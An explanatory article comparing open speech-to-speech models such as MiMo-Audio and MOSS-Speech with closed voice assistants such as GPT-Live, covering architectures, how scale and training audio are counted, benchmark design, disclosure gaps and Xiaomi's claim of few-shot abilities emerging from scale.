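# Open speech-to-speech models and frontier voice assistants: differences in size, training audio and ability

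## How speech-to-speech models work and how their scale is counted

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes in speech and produces speech, without a separate transcription system in front of it. Developers build these models mainly for voice assistants. Some are open, meaning anyone can download the weights (the trained numbers that make up the network), although the developer may keep the training data private. MiMo-Audio, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in 2025, is an open model. Others are closed, like the audio version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2024. Customers use closed models through an app or a programming interface and cannot download the weights.

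Outside researchers can examine the internals of open speech-to-speech models but not closed ones. How far their findings apply to closed systems depends partly on how different the two groups are, which people usually judge by scale and benchmark scores. Both measures need explanation, because "scale" can refer to at least three quantities with no fixed conversion between them, and the best-known benchmarks mostly grade text.

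### From waveform to waveform

Most current designs add audio parts to a language model that already had its main training on text. This language model, called the backbone, does most of the computation. *MiMo-Audio* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2025) describes one such design from end to end. Suppose a user asks this model a four-second question.

The recording has 24,000 samples a second, so the question is 96,000 numbers long. A fixed calculation turns these into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band, with 100 columns a second. The audio encoder, a 32-layer network, compresses the 400 columns into 100 vectors, or 25 a second. A quantizer then replaces each vector with eight integers, using a method called residual vector quantization. The first integer is the index of the closest match in a table of 1,024 stored vectors. The second is the index of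 the entry in another table that best fits the remaining error, and each further integer corrects what is still left. These integers are the audio tokens, or codes, and the question now consists of 800 of them.

That is a lot of positions for a question of about ten words, so the interface, the small network between the audio side and the backbone, shortens the sequence. MiMo-Audio's interface looks up a vector for each code and adds up the eight vectors in each frame. It then runs four neighbouring frames through six more layers and joins the results into one vector of the width the backbone expects. Xiaomi calls this a patch. The question comes to 25 patches, and the 7-billion-parameter backbone processes each one as it would a text token.

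The answer follows the reverse path. Xiaomi trained the model to alternate five text tokens with five audio patches until the text is complete, then finish with audio alone. Five patches last only 0.8 seconds, so the text normally runs ahead of the sound and guides it. A second small network, the patch decoder, expands each patch into four frames of eight codes. Later codes in a frame depend on earlier ones, which makes it hard to produce all eight together. The decoder therefore starts the codes from each table one step after those from the previous table, and a patch takes eleven steps. The tokenizer's own decoder and a vocoder (a network that synthesises sound) then turn the codes into a waveform.

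Plenty of models use no codes on the input side. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CONVEXLLM*, take continuous vectors from Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, average every four into one and pass the result to an interface. They compare three kinds. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that maps the vectors into the backbone's input space. A Q-Former uses a set of learned query vectors to collect information from the encoder's output. Their own interface, C-GATE, scores every entry in the backbone's table of text embeddings (the vectors that stand for written tokens), keeps the best 16 and outputs a weighted average:

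$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_{v \in S_t} \alpha_{t,v}\,\mathbf{E}_v, \qquad \alpha_{t,v} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v \in S_t} \alpha_{t,v} = 1$$

Here $t$ is a position in the audio, $S_t$ is the set of 16 chosen entries, $\mathbf{E}_v$ is the embedding of entry $v$ and $\alpha_{t,v}$ is its weight. The idea is that a backbone trained on text should process sound better when it arrives as a blend of vectors the backbone already uses. None of the three interfaces was best on every task. ConvexLLM answers in text, so it covers only the first half of the speech-to-speech path.

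The choice of audio tokens also limits how much of a voice reaches the backbone. Semantic tokens, which developers derive from speech recognisers or similar networks, follow the words closely but lose much of the fine acoustic detail. Acoustic tokens come from audio compression and preserve the sound, but they are harder to line up with text. Xiaomi encoded and rebuilt the same English recordings with several tokenizers and measured how similar the rebuilt voice was to the original speaker. Its own tokenizer scored 0.85 at 1.55 kilobits a second, and the one from GLM-4-Voice, another open model, scored 0.12 at 0.175 kilobits a second. Xiaomi's tokenizer used almost nine times as many bits, so the scores don't compare the designs fairly, but they do show how much of a voice tokenization can discard.

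Paralinguistic information, meaning whatever a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, emphasis, age or hesitation, is often lost first. Recognising a user's tone and speaking expressively are separate abilities. If a user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, a model can respond well only if information about the shake passes through the encoder and interface and affects which words the backbone picks. Saying those words gently requires control of prosody (the pitch, rhythm, loudness and stress of speech), which depends on the output tokens and the networks that turn them into sound. ConvexLLM could in principle recognise tone well even though it produces no speech, while a system with a very expressive synthesiser may never receive the user's tone.

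### Cascades and full-duplex models

A cascade, the older and still common arrangement, chains a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes a typical cascade in which Whisper transcribes the question, GPT-4o writes an answer and OpenAI's TTS-1 reads it aloud. Only text passes between the stages, so if someone says "I'm fine" in a shaky voice, GPT-4o receives the words but not the shakiness.

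In exchange, the text model doesn't have to be retrained on audio, which could damage its existing abilities. In *VoiceBench*, a set of spoken test questions for voice assistants, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) also found that their simple cascade was slightly more robust to background noise than the single models they tested. They suggest that transcription works as a crude noise filter, which seems plausible, though they didn't test this separately.

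The single model described above still takes turns. It answers only after the system determines that the user has finished, usually with a small detector that flags silence. A full-duplex model, such as the open model Moshi (2024), keeps taking in the user's audio while it speaks, so the user can interrupt it or murmur agreement without stopping the system and starting a new turn. It has to process pauses as well as speech, so each minute of conversation adds a minute of input whether or not anyone is talking.

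### Three quantities called scale

The first quantity is the number of parameters in the backbone. Among the open assistants that Chen and colleagues tested, Mini-Omni has a backbone of half a billion parameters and LLaMA-Omni one of 8 billion. VITA uses Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer holds several parallel blocks and a router sends each token through only some of them. The total parameter count of such a model determines how much memory it needs, and the smaller active count determines how much computation each token takes. In a dense model the two counts are the same. Developers also differ in which parts they count. MiMo-Audio's "7B" refers to its backbone, and its tokenizer adds another 1.2 billion parameters.

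The second and third quantities are audio hours and audio tokens. The conversion between them depends entirely on the tokenizer and the interface. Xiaomi reports that its main training corpus contains over 100 million hours of audio. Exactly 100 million hours would be 360 billion seconds. The tokenizer emits 25 frames a second with eight codes each, or 200 codes a second, which makes 72 trillion codes. But the backbone receives only 6.25 patches a second, which makes 2.25 trillion patches.

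The VoiceBench recordings average 39.68 words in 17.39 seconds, or about 2.3 words a second. Ordinary conversation may be faster or slower, so the first row below is only a rough guide.

| Unit | Per second | Per hour | In 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, at VoiceBench's speaking rate | 2.3 | 8,200 | 0.8 trillion |
| MiMo-Audio patches | 6.25 | 22,500 | 2.25 trillion |
| MiMo-Audio frames | 25 | 90,000 | 9 trillion |
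| MiMo-Audio codes | 200 | 720,000 | 72 trillion |

The same recordings can correctly be counted as 72 trillion tokens or as 2.25 trillion, a factor of 32. Xiaomi counts each patch as one token. It reports 2.4 trillion audio tokens for the second stage of training, which works out to 107 million hours and is consistent with the headline figure.

Even with an agreed unit, there would be no fixed way to convert between hours, tokens and parameters. Doubling the active parameters roughly doubles the computation for each patch but gives the model no new voices or accents to learn from, while doubling the audio adds speech without increasing the model's capacity. A larger text-trained backbone also brings knowledge from its text that no realistic amount of recorded speech would replace.

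What a model learns from an hour of audio also depends on whether it has to predict the audio, code by code, or only transcribe it. In the first stage of MiMo-Audio's training, Xiaomi scored the model only on its text predictions, so the audio was just input. In the second stage, Xiaomi gave errors on text tokens a weight of 100 and errors on the eight audio codes in each frame weights from 12 down to 1.

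The totals also depend on which hours are counted. The first stage used another 1.4 trillion speech-related tokens, about 62 million hours at the same rate. Whether to add those depends on whether one is counting distinct recordings or hours processed. Xiaomi also trained the tokenizer on more than 11 million hours, and a separate synthesiser, which produced practice dialogues for the model, on more than 7 million. Hsu and colleagues give fewer than 0.3 million hours for ConvexLLM, but that covers only adaptation, and their Whisper encoder had already been trained on a great deal of speech. Comparing 0.3 million hours with 100 million therefore understates the audio that went into ConvexLLM, by an amount that can't be worked out from those two figures.

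### How the benchmarks are built

VoiceBench tests whether an assistant answers a spoken request well. The published version has 6,783 items in eight subsets, and each item is a request with no follow-up.

| Subset | Items | Content | Speech | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | Open questions and requests | Synthetic | Judge model, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | Open questions | Real | Judge model, 1 to 5 |
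| SD-QA | 553 | Factual questions with a reference answer | Real | Judge model and answer-matching program |
| MMSU | 3,074 | Exam questions from the text benchmark MMLU-Pro | Synthetic | Multiple choice |
| OBQA | 455 | Science questions | Synthetic | Multiple choice |
| BBH | 1,000 | Short reasoning puzzles | Real | Accuracy |
| IFEval | 345 | Requests with strict format rules | Synthetic | Rule-based checks |
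| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests | Synthetic | Share refused |

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, which receives a transcript of the request and the assistant's reply and returns only a score. The overall figure is the plain average of the eight subset scores, after multiplying the 1-to-5 scores by 20. MMSU supplies 45% of the items but only an eighth of the overall figure, so one CommonEval answer moves the average about 15 times as far as one MMSU answer. The lowest possible score on the two judged subsets is 20, and blind guessing earns about 25 on four-option questions. A program detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an assistant that apologised because it couldn't make out the request would presumably count as safe.

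Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024, preprint) built *VoiceBench* from written items. For the synthetic subsets, GPT-4o rewrote each text for pronunciation, spelling out numbers, symbols and abbreviations, and Google's synthesiser then read it aloud. One item, for example, is the question "What's the placebo phenomenon?", given either as text or as a clip of a voice asking it. For a multiple-choice item, the clip contains the question, all four options and a closing instruction that ends "Select one of the following: A, B, C, or D." An average MMSU clip lasts 23.6 seconds. MiMo-Audio's backbone would receive it as about 148 patches and have to identify the option letters from them, whereas the written version is about 53 words, supplied as text tokens. The drop in score from the written to the spoken version is called the modality gap.

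The benchmark also has variants that deliberately include different accents, echo, noise or slips of the tongue. In one version of the placebo question, the speaker first says "nocebo" and then corrects the mistake.

Synthetic speech makes the test somewhat easier. When Chen and colleagues replaced the real CommonEval recordings with synthetic ones, every model they compared scored higher. The order of the models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.87), but VITA's score rose from 2.15 to 3.21 out of 5. The judge model appears sound because it agreed closely with human graders, though that check covered only 50 answers per subset.

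A bigger limitation is that VoiceBench grades only the text of the reply. One task is to write a cover letter in verse with at least five passages marked by asterisks, which can't be spoken. Chen and colleagues say that their tasks can be solved from the words alone and overlook paralinguistic cues, so a cascade is not penalized on this benchmark for discarding the user's tone.

Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. Hsu and colleagues report a VoiceBench "Overall" that averages eleven subsets and uses GPT-5.4 as the judge, so it doesn't match the eight-subset figure. MMSU is also the name of a separate 5,000-item benchmark of speech perception and reasoning, which appears in *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on audio reasoning.

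Big Bench Audio has 1,000 reasoning puzzles, 250 from each of four categories, spoken in 23 synthetic voices. Artificial Analysis transcribes the spoken answers and has a judge model mark them right or wrong. The benchmark makes up a quarter of the company's combined index for voice models, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

*MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) differs in that its questions are about the sound itself. It pairs 10,000 audio clips, averaging ten seconds, with written multiple-choice questions. The clips cover speech, music and environmental sound, and come from 13 existing collections, with a preference for real recordings. Experts wrote the questions and answers, a second team removed ambiguous items, and GPT-4 added further answer options. Some of the 27 skills tested concern paralinguistic information, such as detecting a shift in a speaker's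 emotion or working out which speaker has which role. Because the model answers by picking a text option, MMAU can test whether it recognises tone but not whether it can speak expressively. MMAU also can't be used to compute a modality gap, because its questions exist only in writing and there are no spoken versions to compare them with.

A model may be able to guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the wording. *Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, a task in DCASE, a yearly challenge on machine analysis of sound, cites research in which models scored above 50% on certain audio benchmarks after the audio was replaced with silence. MMAU may not be one of those benchmarks, but its multiple-choice format carries the same risk. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) is a harder successor with long recordings, questions about several clips at once and questions about where a sound comes from.

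The original MMAU is still widely used, often in a reduced form. Sakshi and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its questions, called test-mini, for tuning a model's settings and kept 9,000 for the main test. Hsu and colleagues and *AudioRSI* both report test-mini scores, so a published "MMAU" result may well come from the tuning questions.

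## What developers disclose about model size and training audio

Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but its developer can still keep the amount of training audio secret. Hsu and colleagues looked for audio totals for the ten models they compared with ConvexLLM and list usable numbers for six. The developers of MiniCPM-o 4.5 gave only "millions" of hours. Those of Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Audio Flamingo 3 gave no total, although the title of Audio Flamingo 3's technical report describes the model as "fully open". The developer of a closed system can withhold both figures, as OpenAI does for its voice model GPT-Live-1.

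### Reported figures for open models

The table gives developers' own figures, with B for billion and M for million. The hours for Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4 Multimodal, Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o 4.5 come from Hsu and colleagues' list. Only Qwen3-Omni has separate total and active parameter counts, because it is the only mixture-of-experts model in the table.

| Model and developer | Year | Parameters | Reported audio | What the figure covers | Replies in |
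|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (Alibaba) | 2024 | 8B | 0.52M hours | Pre-training on speech, music and other sounds | Text |
| Moshi (Kyutai) | 2024 | 7B | 7M hours | Pre-training | Speech |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 2025 | 5.6B | About 2M hours | Speech with transcripts | Text |
| Kimi-Audio (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 7B backbone | About 13M hours | Pre-training | Speech |
| Step-Audio 2 (StepFun) | 2025 | 8B in the open "mini" version | 1.356 trillion tokens | Text and audio together | Speech |
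| MiMo-Audio (Xiaomi) | 2025 | 7B backbone, 1.2B tokenizer | Over 100M hours | Main training corpus | Speech |
| MOSS-Speech (OpenMOSS) | 2025 | 8B backbone | 9M hours collected, about 4M kept | Pre-training | Speech |
| Qwen3-Omni (Alibaba) | 2025 | 30B total, 3B active | 20M hours | Audio encoder only | Speech |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (OpenBMB) | 2026 | 9B | "Millions" of hours | No breakdown | Speech |
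| ConvexLLM (Hsu and colleagues) | 2026 | 9B backbone | At most 0.27M hours | Adaptation only | Text |

Among the models that researchers usually compare, the disclosed amount of training audio varies far more than model size, which falls in a narrow range. SALMONN, an older 13-billion-parameter model that answers in text, used the least audio on Hsu and colleagues' list, about 4,400 hours. MiMo-Audio used at least 22,000 times as much, with a backbone roughly half as large.

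The figures in the audio column also measure different things, and the differences are big enough to change the ranking. ConvexLLM's is an upper bound on the audio processed. Hsu and colleagues counted training examples, 14.3 million in each of the first two stages and 3.8 million in the third, and assumed that every one was a clip of the maximum length, 30 seconds:

$$(14.3 + 14.3 + 3.8) \times 10^6 \times 30\ \text{s} = 9.72 \times 10^8\ \text{s} \approx 270{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

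They give 271,000, presumably from unrounded counts. The real total must be lower, since many clips are shorter and some of the third-stage examples were text. A recording that came up twice counts twice. The bound leaves out the 5 million hours OpenAI used to train the Whisper encoder.

*MOSS-Speech* (SII OpenMOSS Team, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown of its training audio. The model generates speech directly, whereas MiMo-Audio writes out the words first. The team collected about 9 million hours of audio from the internet and used a detector to remove everything that wasn't speech, which left roughly 4 million hours. They transcribed about 1.5 million of those hours, which were in English and Chinese and came mainly from podcasts. Another 2.3 million hours, mainly from videos, have no transcripts. Because ordinary talk contains few facts per hour, the team also added 142,000 hours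 of synthetic speech, made by having a synthesiser read educational web pages aloud.

That gives 3.9 million hours in all. Training went through this collection about once in the first stage and twice in the second, so the model processed the equivalent of nearly 12 million hours. It received less audio than that, because the podcast material alternates between chunks of audio and chunks of transcript, each covering three to six seconds of speech, and the model gets only the words for the transcript chunks. This makes 9 million, 4 million and 12 million hours all defensible descriptions of the same training run. MOSS-Speech looks about level with Kimi-Audio's 13 million hours if the 12 million figure is used, but has less than a third as much if the 4 million figure is used.

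StepFun's figure for Step-Audio 2, 1.356 trillion tokens, is even harder to compare because it combines text and audio. MOSS-Speech's tokenizer produces 12.5 tokens per second, or 45,000 per hour. If Step-Audio 2 used the same rate and all its tokens were audio, the total would be about 30 million hours. If half the tokens were text, it would be about 15 million hours. A tokenizer producing twice as many tokens per second would halve either estimate.

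When a model starts from another speech model, its own training audio is only part of the total. Nvidia's full-duplex model PersonaPlex starts from Moshi's weights, so a count of PersonaPlex's own training audio would leave out the 7 million hours used to train Moshi.

Parameter counts are more reliable, but they also depend on what the developer includes. Nvidia describes Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, an open transcription model, as having 30 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active. Diario TI's *Nvidia anuncia Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, un modelo abierto de transcripción* (2026) explains that the model's technical sheet lists 34 billion and 4.3 billion because it counts the audio encoder. The discrepancy can be proportionally larger for small models. In *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, an issue of his newsletter, Bartlett (2026) notes that Alibaba's page for the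 synthesiser Qwen3-TTS-0.6B lists 0.9 billion parameters, 50% more than its name suggests. MOSS-Speech's "8B" refers to the text model it started from. The team kept that model's 36 layers and added a parallel copy of the last four to predict speech, so the finished network is somewhat larger.

This matters for claims that one 7-billion-parameter model beats another "of the same size", but it matters little when one model is ten times larger than the other.

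### Published weights without published data

Developers of open models often describe their training mixture in some detail. For the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of ConvexLLM, Hsu and colleagues give the probability of drawing an example from each of four groups of sources: 35% for transcription, 15% for spoken instructions derived from transcripts, 35% for conversation and audio understanding, and 15% for plain text. These proportions can be more informative than the total amount of data, because a large collection that is rarely sampled may influence the model less than a small one that is sampled constantly.

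Still, nobody outside the team could rebuild ConvexLLM from this description, because the third group includes in-house data. MOSS-Speech has a similar limitation. To teach it to behave as an assistant, the OpenMOSS team took public collections of written questions and answers and used GPT-5, through OpenAI's paid API, to adapt them for speech. GPT-5 turned tables and formulas into words, shortened long replies, corrected obvious errors and suggested an emotional tone for the reading. The team then voiced the results with commercial speech synthesis software, mainly Seed-TTS, using many voices for the users and one for the assistant.

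The final set has more than 1.5 million question-and-answer pairs, which are separate from the 4 million hours. If MOSS-Speech's delivery sounds convincing, that may be partly because of Seed-TTS. Some open models get part of their behaviour from closed systems, so the two groups are less independent than they appear in a comparison.

Nvidia released Granary v2, a collection of 463,062 hours of speech in 48 languages from 16 existing sources, alongside Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe. According to Diario TI, Nvidia cautions that the collection doesn't fully match the model's training data, and users have to get the original recordings separately under each source's licence.

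### Voxtral 3

The French developer Mistral released its first Voxtral models in 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They take speech or text and answer in text. Hugging Face's *Voxtral* page lists two downloadable versions, with 3 billion and 24 billion parameters. (Hugging Face is the site where most developers publish their weights.)

The third generation, from October 2026, has different terms. Mistral's announcement, *Voxtral 3*, offers it through an interface hosted in the EU or "for self-deployment on your own infrastructure". Self-deployment does not require an open release, since a company can supply model files to a paying customer without letting the public download them. Bartlett checked Hugging Face in the week after the launch and found nothing, although every earlier Voxtral had been posted there. He also describes the new speech synthesiser as available only through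 the interface. According to the entry *Voxtral 3* (2026) in the software directory TrustList, customers arrange on-premises use with Mistral, and neither a licence nor an open-weights release is stated.

The evidence that the weights are unpublished comes mostly from Bartlett's check, since TrustList relies on Mistral's announcement and is a weak source on its own. Bartlett's check is accurate as of 26 October 2026, but Mistral could publish the files later.

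Voxtral 3 is therefore a closed system in the sense used here, but Mistral discloses the rough size of its transcription models and some details of their training. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical account from December 2026, names the text models from which the company built its two transcription models. The larger one starts from Mistral Small 4, whose name on Hugging Face includes "119B". The smaller one starts from Ministral 3B, and Mistral gives its finished size as 4 billion parameters. The account also describes four phases of training, the longest of which exposes the model to "a large variety of audios".

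Neither transcription model can hold a conversation by itself. Mistral's voice agent is a cascade, and it has no fixed size because the customer chooses the text model that does the reasoning. TrustList gives prices of $0.04 a minute with Mistral Small 4 and $0.08 with a larger text model.

### GPT-Live

OpenAI's current voice product divides the work similarly, although its voice component is a speech-to-speech model. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users from July 2026, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users. Both are full-duplex. The card gives no parameter count for either model and no figure for hours or tokens of audio.

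OpenAI says its training data includes public information from the internet, information from partner companies, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It describes the data for its other models the same way, so the description reveals nothing specific to speech. For its safety tests, OpenAI drew on real recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations to help improve its models, but it doesn't disclose how much of this material went into training. Recordings of people talking to an assistant are scarce outside the companies that run one, and the OpenMOSS team used synthetic speech to make up for the lack of them.

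System cards report on safety, which partly explains why OpenAI's disclose so little about model size and training audio. OpenAI introduced its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) as part of "an end-to-end safety assessment", and the GPT-Live card deals mainly with harmful content, outside testing and monitoring. A technical report such as Xiaomi's explains how a model works, so it includes the architecture and the data. But OpenAI could publish a technical report too, and a system card's focus on safety is a poor reason for not disclosing model sizes anywhere.

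The card shows that GPT-Live is more than one model. GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version "can also delegate more complex work to our other models". OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page for software developers describes this as handing "reasoning and tool use to a backend agent". If a traveller asks for the cheapest way to rebook a missed flight, for example, GPT-Live-1 can handle the conversation while the backend agent searches for flights and compares fares. The backend could in principle be many times larger than the voice model. OpenAI charges $0.05 per minute of voice and bills for the backend separately.

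A third part of the system checks what the user and the model say during the conversation. It can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Developers who build on GPT-Live can configure the delegation, so two products with the same voice model may handle hard questions differently. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-Live-1, and a single count could not describe the whole system.

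OpenAI's safety ratings suggest that its voice product gets some of its ability from other models, to which the voice models can delegate work. Its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating dangerous capabilities, covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that neither voice model could plausibly rate "High" in any of these areas without delegation. It skipped the self-improvement tests because both models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, on several tests of intelligence. OpenAI ran the card's own safety evaluations with delegation switched on, to match the product.

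GPT-Live's delegation to a backend model complicates any benchmark comparison with open models. When GPT-Live solves a spoken reasoning puzzle, the backend may have done the reasoning, whereas MiMo-Audio has to solve the same puzzle with its own 7-billion-parameter backbone. A fair test would either switch off GPT-Live's delegation or let MiMo-Audio delegate to a large model too.

OpenAI's card also doesn't specify whether the voice model sends the user's audio or a written request to the backend, which the card calls "our other models." If the request is written, the backend receives information about the user's tone only if GPT-Live-1 includes it in the text.

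GPT-Live-1 is no longer the latest version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1. Other companies may differ from OpenAI in what they disclose about products such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Live or xAI's Grok Voice 3.0.

### Whether open models approach the size of closed ones

Most of the models in the table have fewer than 10 billion parameters, but some open models are much larger. StepFun's first Step-Audio, from 2025, reportedly has about 130 billion. LongCat-Flash-Omni, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released later that year, reportedly has about 560 billion in total, with 27 billion active for each token. Compared with a dense model with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, it does almost four times as much computation per token and has 80 times as many parameters for storing what it has learned.

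Outsiders don't know whether that approaches the size of a closed voice model, and any parameter count quoted for GPT-Live-1 is an outside estimate. Price is one of the few clues available, but a poor one. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 a minute excluding the backend, while Mistral's whole cascade costs $0.04 a minute with a text model of about 119 billion parameters. Profit margins, hardware and the number of users sharing a machine could all account for the difference, so these prices are compatible with a wide range of sizes.

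GPT-Live-1 may not be as large as its developer's leading text model, though people often presume that leading companies' voice models are. A full-duplex model has to keep up with the conversation continuously, which favours a small number of active parameters, and a model that can pass difficult work to a backend has less need to be large. Leading text models may have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and LongCat-Flash-Omni is the only one of these open models in that range. GPT-Live-1 could plausibly be smaller than LongCat-Flash-Omni, but its backend seems much more likely to be very large.

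A very large open model may also be too large for many researchers to study. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of LongCat-Flash-Omni take up about 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 14 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. Processing audio would require more. Hsu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter ConvexLLM on 16 H100s, so loading LongCat-Flash-Omni would take up nearly all of that hardware. The largest model in their comparison was SALMONN, with 13 billion parameters.

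## The case that more training audio brings new abilities

Xiaomi believes that training MiMo-Audio on an unusually large amount of audio gave it abilities that models trained on less audio don't have. If so, a closed system trained on even more speech might have abilities that no open model has, and experiments on open models wouldn't reveal them.

### The argument from text models

The precedent is GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained only to predict the next token of text, yet it could translate a sentence or answer a quiz question from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot or in-context learning. In *MiMo-Audio*, Xiaomi argues that speech models in 2025 still needed fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) for each new task, and that GPT-3's method could remove that need under two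 conditions.

One condition is that the audio tokens preserve everything in the speech signal. If a podcast has two hosts and one is hoarse, a model needs to have kept track of both voices and the echo of the room to predict the sound when the hoarse host starts talking again. If the tokens carry only the words, a model can predict them well without learning to track voices or echo. The other condition is scale. Xiaomi treats next-token prediction as a form of compression, since a model that predicts speech well can encode it in fewer bits. The team hypothesizes that good enough compression lets a model pick up new speech tasks from examples alone.

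This implies that a model trained on enough audio will begin to do tasks nobody trained it to do. Xiaomi calls its tokens "lossless", which is an overstatement, because the backbone receives only eight of the 20 codes that the tokenizer can produce for each frame. The tokens still preserved the speaker's voice better than those from any of the six other tokenizers in Xiaomi's comparison.

### Two training stages

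Xiaomi collected podcasts, audiobooks, news, interviews and conference recordings. Its software separated the speakers, transcribed them and removed noisy or unsafe segments. One model then scored the transcripts for knowledge and reasoning, and another wrote captions describing the voice, emotional style and background.

The first stage of training used 2.6 trillion tokens, of which 1.2 trillion were text and 1.4 trillion were speech-related. The material was plain text, passages that switch between speech and text, recordings with transcripts, and recordings with captions. Because Xiaomi scored only the text predictions, this stage trained the backbone and the input-side patch encoder but not the output-side patch decoder.

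The second stage used 5 trillion tokens, 2.6 trillion of text and 2.4 trillion of audio. Xiaomi kept the earlier kinds of material and added examples of continuing a recording, reading a text aloud, and speaking in a style that a written instruction describes. It scored the model's predictions of both text and audio, and trained every part of the model, including the patch decoder.

The pre-training included reading aloud and following style instructions as well as predicting raw speech. Xiaomi says the training data contained no voice conversion, but both of these tasks give a model practice at controlling a voice. Some of the apparent generalisation may come from that practice, and a team that trained on the same hours of audio without these tasks might get a different result.

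### The few-shot tests and the reported jump

Xiaomi tested the base model, which had been pre-trained but not yet tuned to act as an assistant. For voice conversion, the prompt contains 16 pairs of recordings, each with speakers A and B saying the same sentence, followed by a new sentence from speaker A. The model has to produce the new sentence in speaker B's voice. The translation test has the same form, with 16 spoken English sentences and their spoken Chinese translations. Xiaomi also tried changing a speaker's emotion or speaking rate and removing noise, but it provides only demonstration clips for these tasks.

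SpeechMMLU tests general knowledge. Xiaomi used a commercial synthesiser to voice 8,549 multiple-choice questions on 34 subjects from the text benchmark MMLU. The test has four versions, because the question and the answer can each be written or spoken. Each prompt includes five examples before the question.

Xiaomi charted scores during training for voice conversion, translation and the two versions of SpeechMMLU with spoken answers. It reports that performance was negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose sharply, kept improving for a while and levelled off. The team calls this a "phase transition" and a "GPT-3 moment" for speech.

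Xiaomi also compared the finished base model with three other open base models of about 7 billion parameters: Baichuan-Audio (from the Chinese developer Baichuan), Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2 mini. The SpeechMMLU scores below are percentages.

| Base model | Written question, written answer | Spoken question, written answer | Written question, spoken answer | Spoken question, spoken answer | Xiaomi's modality gap |
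|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Audio | 71.1 | 29.9 | 16.7 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.7 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 58.9 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 74.1 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 22.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 72.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 3.4 |

Xiaomi calculates the modality gap by subtracting the fully spoken score from the fully written one, so its gap includes points lost in speaking the answer as well as in listening to the question. When the question is spoken but the answer is still written, the gap is 3.0 points for MiMo-Audio and 2.8 for Kimi-Audio, even though Kimi-Audio's reported training audio is about an eighth of MiMo-Audio's. On this test, the extra audio doesn't seem to have improved how well the model understands spoken questions.

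Kimi-Audio scored 0.0% and 11.8% when answering in speech, well below the 25% that random guessing would earn on these four-option questions. It scored 70.7% on the written version, so it clearly has the knowledge and was probably failing to give a usable spoken answer in this prompt format. The four models also differ in tokenizer and training recipe. MiMo-Audio generates text slightly ahead of the audio, so its spoken answers can draw on the backbone's ability with text. A model with less training in this could do badly on the test no matter how many hours of speech it had processed.

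Results on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about sounds, also suggest that few-shot scores exaggerate the differences between models. The base version of MiMo-Audio scored 66.0 and that of Kimi-Audio 28.6, a difference of 37 points. The versions tuned to follow instructions scored 74.9 and 68.2, a difference of 7. The smaller difference is a better guide to what a finished assistant can do, though Xiaomi could fairly reply that few-shot learning is meant to work without such tuning.

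### The tuned model against closed systems

Xiaomi tuned the base model on another 100 billion tokens of transcription, speech generation, dialogue and audio questions to make MiMo-Audio-7B-Instruct, which came close to several closed models or beat them. In the table, MMAR tests reasoning about mixed speech, music and other sounds. InstructTTSEval tests whether speech follows a written description of its style, with a Gemini model as the judge.

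| Benchmark | MiMo-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 74.9 | 71.8 | – |
| MMAU-Pro | 53.4 | 59.2 | 52.5 (GPT-4o audio) |
| MMAR | 63.6 | 65.6 | 63.5 (GPT-4o audio) |
| Big Bench Audio, written answers | 72.9 | – | 70.2 (GPT-4o audio) |
| Big Bench Audio, spoken answers | 60.2 | – | 67.2 (GPT-4o audio) |
| InstructTTSEval, Chinese | 70.5 | – | 51.1 (GPT-4o-mini-tts) |

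On Big Bench Audio, MiMo-Audio lost 12.7 points when it had to answer aloud, while GPT-4o lost 3.0. The small gap on SpeechMMLU therefore didn't hold for longer reasoning. The GPT-4o version tested on this benchmark was a preview from December 2024, nine months older than Xiaomi's report.

These scores are weak evidence on whether more audio produces new abilities, because the model got them after fine-tuning. More audio also didn't make the model better at everything. On a standard English transcription test, MiMo-Audio got 3.50% of words wrong, compared with 1.87% for Step-Audio 2 mini and 2.13% for Kimi-Audio. Xiaomi acknowledges that the tuned model mispronounces formulas and sometimes changes voice during a conversation, and that the base model's few-shot learning is limited, for instance when the speech should have background music.

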